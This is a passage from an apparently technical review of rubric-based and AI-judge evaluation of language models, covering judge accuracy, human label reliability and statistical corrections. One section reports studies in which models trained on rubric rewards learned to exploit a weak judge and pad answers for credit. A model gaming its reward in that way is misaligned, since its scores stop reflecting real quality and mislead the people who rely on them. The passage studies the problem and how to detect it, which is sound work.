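Two lawyers agreed on relevance only about half the time, so one lawyer's labels would partly reflect personal preference. The developer should first have several lawyers agree on what a particular kind of client needs to know. An expert can decline to label a case outside her specialty, but according to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), it remains unclear whether an AI judge can recognise when it lacks the basis for a reliable verdict.

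The largest gap in the evidence is in law. Four studies, by Karp, Enguehard, Pradhan, Namazov and their respective colleagues, compared people with AI judges, but all the judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so the results may understate what current models can do. However, current models also write more convincing legal arguments, and none of the four studies tested a judge on those.

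## Rubrics and what they leave to human judgement

AI judges of medical and legal answers did best when someone had already divided the task into narrow questions. A rubric does this with a list of weighted criteria. Once an expert has written the list, a judge model can apply it to any number of responses. But the judge may misread a criterion, and a bad response can score well even when the judge reads every criterion correctly.

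### Turning criteria into a score

The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

score = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall". With those weights, a rubric for the woman on warfarin who has a sore back might look like this:

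| Criterion | Weight | Ibuprofen, with dose and food advice | Paracetamol, with dose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a painkiller | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the usual dose | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Says whether to take it with food | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids drugs that are dangerous with warfarin | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Score on the first three criteria | | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.00 | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 |
| Score on all four | | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 |

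The dangerous answer scores higher on the first three criteria, and a better judge would not change that. Adding the fourth criterion puts the answers in the right order, but the dangerous one still scores 0.69 because its points on the other criteria partly make up for the risk. A developer who wants such answers to fail outright has to make the fourth criterion a condition for passing instead of adding it to the total.

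When the formula has a single criterion that a program can test, it describes an ordinary automatic checker. Rubrics can also supplement a checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematical solutions whose final answers are correct.

A judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall rating instead of adding up the weights. This worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, but makes it harder to see why a response scored badly.

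### Testing whether a rubric is under-specified

A rubric is under-specified if qualified people can apply it in good faith and still reach different verdicts, or if it passes responses they would reject. To test for this, a developer can have several qualified people independently judge whether they would accept each of the same responses, and only then apply the rubric. Pharmacists would all agree that the ibuprofen answer meets the first three criteria, so only their overall verdicts would reveal that the rubric is missing something.

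The raters then go through their disagreements, which can have four causes:

| Cause | Example | What settles the disagreement | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | Raters differ on whether the answer must ask about other medicines, which the rubric does not mention | A new criterion that all of them accept | Have people decide what they want and revise the rubric |
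| Careless rating | One rater overlooked a warning in the last paragraph | Reading the response again | Correct the label |
| Difference of values | One rater wants every risk listed, while another thinks the list would frighten the patient | Neither more facts nor clearer wording | Have the people responsible choose a policy, or keep both labels |
| Lack of knowledge | One rater does not know that aspirin is also risky with warfarin | A reliable source | Use an expert |

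More human judgement about what a good response is is needed only when the rubric is missing criteria or people's values differ. If a rater lacks the relevant knowledge, rewording the rubric will not help, and collecting more votes from people who also lack it may only make a wrong label look more certain.

When raters disagree, it makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check. The raters reread the response, look up any disputed facts, and then try to agree on a clearer criterion. If they still disagree, they probably hold different values. They should write down their reasons before talking, because a confident rater may otherwise persuade the others and hide a real difference. If rereading settles 18 of 20 disagreements, the rubric probably needs little work, however low the raters' kappa was.

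People can also disagree with their own earlier labels. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine practitioners as they used a tool for writing criteria and grading a model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they learned what the criteria should be by grading, so they kept refining the criteria and even changed earlier grades. The researchers called this "criteria drift" and concluded that nobody can settle all the criteria before seeing outputs. Nine people working on one task cannot show how common the problem is, but it takes little effort to grade a small sample before writing the rubric and then grade the same sample again with it.

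### When the judge misapplies the rubric

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately judge models apply single criteria. The researchers collected instructions with rubrics that people had written or checked, and had open models respond. Four judge models then marked each response against its whole rubric. The researchers discarded the criteria on which all four agreed and had the judges mark the rest again, one at a time. The 2,034 criteria on which the judges now agreed became the easier items. For the others, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 criteria on which those two models agreed became the harder items.

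The study tested 18 judges, 12 of them on the harder items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3 (a J of 0.11 to 0.70). GPT-4o, a common judge for this kind of benchmark, scored 84.41% on the easier items and 55.97% on the harder ones.

The harder items include only criteria on which capable judges kept disagreeing, so they are not typical. The labels are also imperfect, and o3 helped to set them. When people labelled a sample of 160 items from both sets, they agreed with the benchmark 85% of the time. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore score only about 85%, roughly the same as o3. Wrong labels explain much less of the lowest score, 55.65%. If 15% of the labels were wrong at random, correcting them would raise that score to only about 58%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a similar benchmark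 for models that carry out tasks such as coding and research, uses only human labels, so no model helped to set them.

AI judges were more accurate when they marked one criterion at a time. When GPT-4.1 gave reasons for its verdicts, its balanced accuracy was 82.17% for single criteria and 70.44% for whole lists. The benchmark may exaggerate this gain, because it includes only criteria on which judges disagreed when marking whole lists. Marking one criterion at a time also costs more, because each criterion requires its own call to the judge.

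The choice of judge can change a benchmark score considerably. When three judges marked whole lists of criteria at once without giving reasons, their scores for the same model ranged from 55% to 80%. When they marked each criterion separately and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

Judges had particular trouble with criteria about staying in a role, where it is often unclear what counts as right or wrong. They also did badly on format criteria, but a program could check many of those instead.

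Yes-or-no criteria also seem easier to apply than finer grades. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short science answers. It matched the human grades 76% of the time when there were two possible grades and 57% when there were five. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.51 to 0.34.

### What happens when a model trains on rubric scores

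In training, a model can learn to produce responses that a judge wrongly credits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the rewards in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, gave them in others. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' verdicts but gave no rewards.

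Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria. It wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If responses truly met 30% of the criteria, its TPR was about 0.77 and its FPR about 0.15. That gives a J of about 0.63, so the judge was informative by that measure.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the training judge gave credit now but had not at the previous check. They calculated

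wrong share = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the model isn't learning to exploit the judge, because ordinary mistakes make up more of the new credits once real improvements become rare. But the medical model's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's rewards kept rising. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose until the end. On this measure, the weak judge's labels were still better than none, but stopping earlier would have produced a better model.

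Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave a response credit, then grouped the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6% it inferred something the response did not state, and in 29.4% it accepted a related but different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Splitting a two-part criterion such as "warns about bleeding and suggests a safer drug" into separate criteria should therefore help with either judge.

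The researchers also found a way to detect when training has stopped helping without collecting more labels. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how probable the same responses would be without it:

gap = average of [log p(response | question) − log p(response | question and rubric)]

The gap, averaged per token, is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of that score. The gap can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric because it uses the rubric as the standard.

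### When the rubric rewards the wrong thing

The strong judge applied the medical rubrics fairly accurately, but that didn't guarantee better answers. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's responses on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something and 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. A model could therefore earn points by adding facts, warnings and headings, with little penalty if some were wrong or irrelevant.

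The 78.4% comes from AI judges, not physicians, and from a single training run, so it doesn't establish that the starting model gave better medical answers. But AI judges have often preferred more detailed answers, which makes their preference for the shorter ones here harder to dismiss. Physicians would have to compare the responses to settle the question. A stronger AI judge might not be enough, since Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained with a reasoning judge also fooled the stronger judge that evaluated them.

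Rubrics that people write can have the same problem. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote a separate rubric for each prompt. Training on these rubrics raised Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare responses, from 30.0% to 46.4%. Adjusted for response length, the win rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%, so longer responses may account for the whole gain.

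### Reference answers and criteria added during training

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a language model can write the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Basis of the judge's rewards | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
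| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric made with a reference answer did about four points better than one made without. This suggests that an expert could write or approve an answer and let a model turn it into criteria. The one-point difference in the table is too small to show that models write better rubrics than people, because a very similar training run elsewhere in the paper scored 37.2%. HealthBench also gives about three quarters of its weight to what a response includes, according to Mahmoud and colleagues, so its scores would not reflect some of the damage they describe.

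Models seem to be worse at writing pitfall criteria, which describe what a response should avoid. Removing these criteria from the model-written rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful ones requires anticipating a model's likely mistakes, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

Rubric writers can also repeat mistakes in the question. One question in the paper's science data asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The model-written rubric includes an important criterion for explaining how immulcifiers work. A response that asked what the word meant would lose the points for that criterion.

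Rezaei and colleagues tried to fill gaps in rubrics during training. For each prompt, their method compares the current model's responses with those from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are removed.

They also worked out how far missing criteria can distort training. If the judge applies the existing criteria correctly, the difference between the update from the incomplete rubric and the update from a complete one is at most

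√E[‖∇ log π‖²] · Σ|wₘ|

The sum covers the weights wₘ of the missing criteria. The first factor measures how strongly the model's parameters affect the probabilities π of its responses. This is an upper limit, so the actual distortion may be much smaller, but adding each missing criterion lowers the limit.

Adding criteria to the human-written rubrics used in training raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. The length-adjusted rate rose much less, from 28.0% to 30.4%, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. Because o3-mini chose the new criteria, the method partly relies on a model's preferences where human judgement is missing. A developer could have people review the proposed criteria, particularly those that appear for many prompts.

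### How reliable are human labels?

Human labels need the same scrutiny as AI labels. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate students compared pairs of answers to 50 questions, and different students saw each pair in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easier pairs, which came from models of different ability, and on 33.2% of the harder pairs, which came from one model.

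Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted with each other on 7.2% and 25.0% of pairs over the full set of questions. This doesn't show that it was a better judge than the humans, because its figures compare it with itself, while the human figures compare two people. A model that repeats the same mistake would still be consistent with itself. Many disagreements on the harder pairs may also be unimportant, because the answers were similar in quality.

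Explicit criteria made the AI judges more consistent. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, its rate of conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%. A fixed rubric would probably help people too, by keeping them from changing their standard between pairs.

**Lay and expert raters.** The 2024 study of diet and mental health questions suggested that lay labels can make an AI judge look better than it is. A rubric can make lay labels more useful, because anyone can check a criterion such as whether an answer mentions bleeding. Gunjal and colleagues aimed for criteria that a rater could check without specialist knowledge. But this may favour criteria about what an answer includes, because a lay rater can more easily see that an answer gives a dose than tell whether the dose is right.

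Human raters can be careless or get tired. In the pronoun study, paying for unusable labels more than doubled the price of each usable label from crowdworkers. Careful work is slow. Feng and colleagues' students took an average of 7.3 minutes for an easier pair and 10.4 minutes for a harder one, so 46 harder pairs would fill an eight-hour day. To check for fatigue, a developer can repeat some early items late in a session and see whether a rater's verdicts have changed.

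A rater can paste a response into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's verdict, so the developer pays the price of a human label for an AI one. The damage is worse if the labels are used to check an AI judge, because the judge may be compared with its own verdicts. If a judge agrees with honest raters 80% of the time and 30% of the labels are copies of its own verdicts, measured agreement will be 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 100% = 86%. Asking raters for written reasons no longer gives much protection, since a chatbot can write those too. Supervised sessions are safer for a small set of important labels.

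**Persuasive wrong answers.** People also miss errors in well-written responses, as the expert graders of mathematical proofs sometimes did. Feng and colleagues warn that raters may favour answers that match their own false beliefs.

Developers can measure a rater's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) by including responses with known verdicts among those she grades. Some of these should be polished but wrong, because a rater tested only on obvious errors would look more reliable than she is.

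### Writing a rubric or labelling responses

Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on each pass over the training data, so four passes would produce 64. Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to write a rubric for one prompt and 5 minutes to label one response. Labelling all 64 responses would take 320 minutes, more than ten times as long as writing the rubric. Writing the rubric takes as long as labelling six responses, so it saves time from the seventh onwards.

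A rubric that takes longer to write has to be used on more responses before it saves time. The legal experts' checklist for summaries of court cases took more than ten hours to write. At 5 minutes per label, it would save time only after more than 120 responses, but it applies to every summary of that kind, not just to one prompt.

An expert also has to check that the judge applies the rubric correctly. Labelling ten responses for this check adds 50 minutes, bringing the total in the first example to 80 minutes, still a quarter of the time needed to label everything. But the expert will have to repeat the check as the model changes, and may have to revise the rubric too.

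These checks can take far more work than writing the rubric. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert. A judge based on Qwen3-8B gave the rewards. Each rubric drew on ten stories graded by the "expert", but the whole procedure used about 3,000 gradings, mostly to choose between versions of the judge's instructions and to detect when training had begun to do harm. At 5 minutes per story, a person would need about 250 hours to do this grading.

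Even so, the procedure used about 50 times fewer gradings than training directly on the expert's scores. It achieved up to 35% of direct training's improvement, compared with 8% for a judge without the rubrics. Training the judge on the expert's gradings worked better, achieving about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer gradings than direct training. In a second experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 planned research projects, rubrics did no better than the judge's ordinary instructions. These results suggest that a short rubric loses some of the information in experts' judgements, although a model played the expert and each rubric had to cover many different tasks.

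The trained judges were much more robust when they learned from the expert's full written feedback than from scores alone. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also use written feedback in *RLBFF* and turn it into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether code is readable. With the same amount of data, reward models trained on these criteria could outperform models trained on ordinary preferences. Experts should therefore record the reason for each label, which developers can later use to improve the rubric or train the judge.

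## Estimating quality from many judge labels and a few human ones

To compare two models, or to learn how often one of them gives unsafe advice, a developer only needs to estimate the share of responses that are acceptable, and even an unreliable judge can help with that. If she knows how often the judge accepts bad responses and how often it rejects good ones, she can correct the estimate without finding out which verdicts were wrong.

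### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

If x is the true share of acceptable responses, a judge accepts a share y = FPR + J · x. Solving for x gives

x = (y − FPR) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 has a J of 0.6. If it accepts 66% of a model's responses, the corrected rate is (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 60%.

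*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same error rates to show that the bias can go in either direction. This judge's raw score is too high for models whose true rate is below 75% and too low for models above it. Correcting each system's score with the judge's error rates for that system also undoes the ranking reversals that can occur when those rates differ between systems.

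Dividing by J also magnifies every error in y. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and 10 points when J is 0.1. A sample of 1,000 judge labels typically has a margin of error of about 3 points, so when J is 0.1 the corrected rate would be uncertain by about plus or minus 30 points.

More judge labels can shrink that part of the error cheaply. But the developer also has to estimate TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of responses that trusted people have labelled. The full variance of the corrected rate is approximately

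[y(1 − y) / n + x² · TPR(1 − TPR) / m₁ + (1 − x)² · FPR(1 − FPR) / m₀] / J²

Here n is the number of judge labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable responses in the calibration set. Only the first term shrinks as the judge labels more responses.

Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations with 1,000 judge labels and 200 human ones. Intervals based on this formula contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. The corrected score can still be less precise than the human labels alone. When half the responses are acceptable, a judge with equal error rates in both directions needs a J of at least 0.71 to beat the same number of human labels. When 83% are acceptable, it needs a J of about 0.8. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot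 Arena votes met the requirement, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. If those labels come from a random sample of the responses, they also show directly how many responses are acceptable. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information:

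estimate = (judge's average on all items) + (average of human label minus judge label on the labelled items)

Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 10,000 responses. People label 200 of them and accept 118, while the judge accepts 130 of the same 200. If "acceptable" counts as 1 and "unacceptable" as 0, the average difference between the human and judge labels is (118 − 130)/200, or −6 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 66% gives an estimate of 60%. The method is right on average whatever the judge's errors are, because the average difference estimates the judge's bias.

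A poor judge can nevertheless make the estimate less precise, because its random errors enter the second term. The remedy is to multiply the judge's labels by a weight w. Let h be the human label and g the judge's:

estimate = w · (average of g on all items) + (average of h − w · g on the labelled items)

The judge's contributions still cancel on average for any w. With unlimited judge labels and n human ones, the variance is

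[Var(h) − 2w · Cov(h, g) + w² · Var(g)] / n

It is smallest when w = Cov(h, g) / Var(g), which gives

(1 − ρ²) · Var(h) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Since Var(h) / n is the variance from human labels alone, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of ρ²:

| Correlation ρ | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|
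| 0.3 | 910 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 750 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 510 | 49% |

Even a 25% saving can be worth having. If an evaluation needs 200 verdicts from oncologists at $1,000 each, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would save $50,000.

For yes-or-no labels, ρ = J · √[x(1 − x) / (y(1 − y))]. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.62, so the methods compare as follows with 200 human labels and unlimited judge labels:

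| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±8.6 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 1 | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best w | ±5.3 points |

In this case the correction formula is worse than ignoring the judge. According to Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found the weighted method more precise than the correction formula. The difference is greatest for bad judges. As J approaches zero, the best weight does too, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the correction formula divides by a number close to zero.

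### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the human labels

Developers most want cheap labels for their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit for this case. Let b be the share of the model's responses that are acceptable, and a the share on which the judge's verdict is correct. If

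0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge labels are then worth no more than a doubling of the human ones, even if there are millions of them.

A second proof extends the limit beyond prediction-powered inference. It shows that no unbiased method has lower variance than the weighted version when labels are pass-or-fail and the human-labelled items are a random sample. The proof covers only methods that don't use the content of the queries and that estimate the judge's error rates from those same human labels.

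The condition a ≤ b means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures. For example, a model might fail on 100 of 1,000 responses, while the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. The judge's verdicts are most useful if it flags all 100 failures and its mistakes are 100 good responses that it also flags. Even then, each of the 200 flagged responses has only a 50% chance of being a failure.

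The variance of the human labels was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Once the judge's labels are known, a fifth of the responses still have a variance of 0.25, the same as a coin toss, and the rest have none. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so ρ² is 1 − 0.05/0.09, or about 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. As failures become rarer, this figure approaches 2 but never reaches it. The proof covers the other ways a judge's mistakes could be distributed and shows that none does better.

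Most other ways of making 100 mistakes in 1,000 labels save far fewer human labels. A judge that accepted all 1,000 responses would also make 100 mistakes, but it would save no human labels. In a task with only two possible answers, the judge may grade by comparing the model's answer with its own. If the model is right whenever the judge is, the judge will share all the model's mistakes and approve them. Dorner and colleagues show that, with such a judge, each human label is worth at most 1.125 human labels used alone.

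They also measured correlations on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, answers from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B replaced the answer key. The gain stayed below two except when these judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model that the theorem doesn't cover. On MT-Bench, the gain from GPT-4's verdicts came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the probability that a judge assigned to an answer, instead of a yes or no, helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate.

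These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it grades, so progress that improves both equally does not remove the limit. A judge that is better than the model can save more human labels. The limit rises to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to a factor of twenty if it makes a tenth as many.

Judging can also be easier than answering, such as when the judge has a correct answer key. A specialised judge trained on plenty of labelled data may be right more often than the model it grades. Sampling each subject separately could help if the judge is strong in some subjects, but when Claude judged GPT-4 on MMLU, the gain exceeded two in only 6 of the 57 subjects.

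The same mathematics applies to human raters. If lay raters are right less often than the model they assess, their labels can at most double the value of the expert labels.

### Certifying that failures are below a limit

Sometimes the developer only has to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit α. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that should wrongly certify a bad model no more than about 5% of the time. They count failures as the positives, so here TPR is the share of failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of good responses that it flags. The test has three steps:

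1. Estimate TPR and FPR from the calibration set.
2. Convert the limit into the share of responses that the judge would flag for a model exactly at the limit: α′ = FPR + J · α.
3. Subtract a safety margin for sampling error, and certify the model only if the judge flags a smaller share than the result:

c = α′ − 1.645 · √[α′(1 − α′) / n + α² · TPR(1 − TPR) / m₁ + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR) / m₀]

In this formula m₁ is the number of failures in the calibration set and m₀ the number of good responses.

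The judge that caught 30 of 50 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 95 of 950 safe ones has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1. For a limit of 10%, α′ is 15%, and with 10,000 judge labels c is 13.1%. The test would certify the model with a true rate of 5%, because the judge flagged 12.5% of its responses, which is below c. The model with a true rate of 9% is too close to the limit to certify, because the judge flagged 14.5% of its responses, which is above c.

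Those figures leave out chance, however. Over many repetitions, the test would certify the 5% model only about 69% of the time. If people labelled 1,000 of its responses and the developer ignored the judge, she would certify it almost every time. Feng and colleagues worked out when the judge helps. If R is the true failure rate, the judge-based test is more likely to certify a good model than the human labels alone if

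J² > [α² · TPR(1 − TPR) / R + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR) / (1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is about 2.6. Even a judge that caught 90% of failures would need an FPR of about 2% or less. The requirement is strict because failures are rare, so a small error in the estimated FPR can be as large as the failure rate.

Feng and colleagues tried the test on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses. It did better than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but prediction-powered inference usually did better than both, especially with poor judges. The argument for their test is that the developer can see how the judge errs, which helps her choose or improve a judge.

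The promised 5% is also only approximate when the calibration set contains few failures. If it contains five and the judge catches them all, the estimated TPR is 1, and the part of the safety margin that covers uncertainty in the TPR falls to zero. Yet a judge with a true TPR of 0.7 would catch all five 17% of the time. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem in their intervals by adding one imaginary correct judgment and one imaginary incorrect one to each count, which would make the estimated TPR 6/7 here.

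### Using bounds on the judge's errors

*Noisy but Valid* also includes a version of the test that uses the judge's exact error rates, and no practical method matched it. Developers don't have the exact rates, but they may know them roughly from earlier work with the same judge. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that combines the usual few human labels and many judge labels with upper and lower bounds on the judge's TPR and FPR.

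The method looks for the failure rate, TPR and FPR that together make the observed labels most probable. With failures as the positives, each response with both labels belongs to one of four groups:

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | R · TPR | R · (1 − TPR) |
| Good response | (1 − R) · FPR | (1 − R) · (1 − FPR) |

The judge flags each of the remaining responses with probability FPR + J · R. A program adjusts the three unknowns step by step to raise the overall probability. It resets TPR or FPR to the nearest bound if either goes out of range.

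Bounds on a judge's TPR and FPR can narrow the estimated failure rate considerably on their own. Suppose a judge flags 15% of a very large set, with a TPR between 0.85 and 0.95 and an FPR between 0.03 and 0.08. The correction formula then puts the failure rate between 8.0% and 14.6% before anyone has labelled a response. The factor-two limit doesn't apply because the bounds come from outside the human labels.

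In simulations, the method without bounds was about as accurate as weighted prediction-powered inference. Adding bounds that contained the judge's true error rates made it clearly more accurate, most of all when there were few human labels or the judge was poor. Shen and colleagues also tested the method with bounds on toxic comments, using 50 human labels, 10,000 judge labels, and bounds based on the judge's error rates on a separate hate-speech dataset. It again had the lowest error of the practical methods. This was an easy case, because the two tasks are similar and the judge's error rates differed by only about 0.01 between them.

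Wrong bounds can introduce a bias that more judge labels cannot remove. If the judge in the example really had an FPR of 0.12 and a TPR of 0.9, the true failure rate would be 3.8%, but a very large set of judge labels would keep the estimate at about 8% or above. In the simulations, narrow bounds centred far from the truth could make the method worse than prediction-powered inference. Wider bounds reduced precision somewhat but were safer.

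### Calibration labels from another class of query

Reusing a calibration set from one class of query on another reduces the need for human labels, which are expensive, but the results depend on what differs between the classes.

If a new class differs from the calibration class only in its share of acceptable responses, the correction formula still works but prediction-powered inference does not. The judge in the earlier example accepts 90% of acceptable responses and 30% of unacceptable ones. In a calibration class where 75% of responses are acceptable, it also accepts 75%, so its labels match the human labels on average. In a new class where half the responses are acceptable, it accepts 60%. Prediction-powered inference with w = 1 would make no adjustment and report 60%, while the correction formula gives the correct share, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction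 formula for this reason, despite its lower precision.

That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates differ too, as they did in the earlier example of a harmful class inside a good average. There, the judge's acceptance rate in the small class rose from 57.5% to 65% as the responses got worse. Correcting these figures with the large class's error rates gives 59% and 69%, so the developer would see a ten-point improvement in a class where the model had stopped giving acceptable responses. Correcting them with the small class's own error rates gives the true values of 50% and 0%, even though the judge's J is negative in that class.

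Fiedler's results show that real judges can vary this much between subjects. When judging answers by Gemma 3 12B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.64 and 0.18.

The judges' error rates also differed depending on which model they graded. In biology, both judges were much better at grading Qwen 2.5 7B than Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but raw scores from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared calibration set made the error worse, putting Gemma 3 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

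The safest calibration set is a random sample of the responses the developer wants to score. It will contain roughly the same mix of query classes as the whole set, so the overall estimate will be right on average even if the judge's error rates differ between classes. Estimating quality for a single class requires human labels from that class.

Before reusing an old calibration set, a developer can label a small sample from the new class and compare the judge's error rates on it with those on the old set. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J with its confidence interval, and warns that an interval containing zero doesn't prove that reuse is safe. In mathematics, the intervals contained zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind Qwen when the two were practically tied.

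A judge can have the same J on two classes but different error rates. For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on one class, and 0.7 and 0.1 on another, has a J of 0.6 on both. If 60% of responses in the second class are acceptable, the judge will accept 46% of all responses in that class. Correcting this figure with the first class's rates would give an estimate of 27% instead of 60%. The developer should therefore compare TPR and FPR separately.

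## Assigning each class of query to a label source

A judge's error rates on one class of query poorly predict its error rates on another, so a developer has to choose a label source for each class. A simple rule would be to use an automatic checker where one exists, an AI judge where the rubric is precise, and people for the rest. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar rule when evaluating a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. Judges score only what a rubric can define, and code handles checks against a known truth.

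The rule is attractive because a developer can apply it using only the queries and the rubric, before anyone has labelled a response. But she can't tell from these how often the chosen source is wrong, and the quality of the labels depends on that.

### Where the simple rule fails

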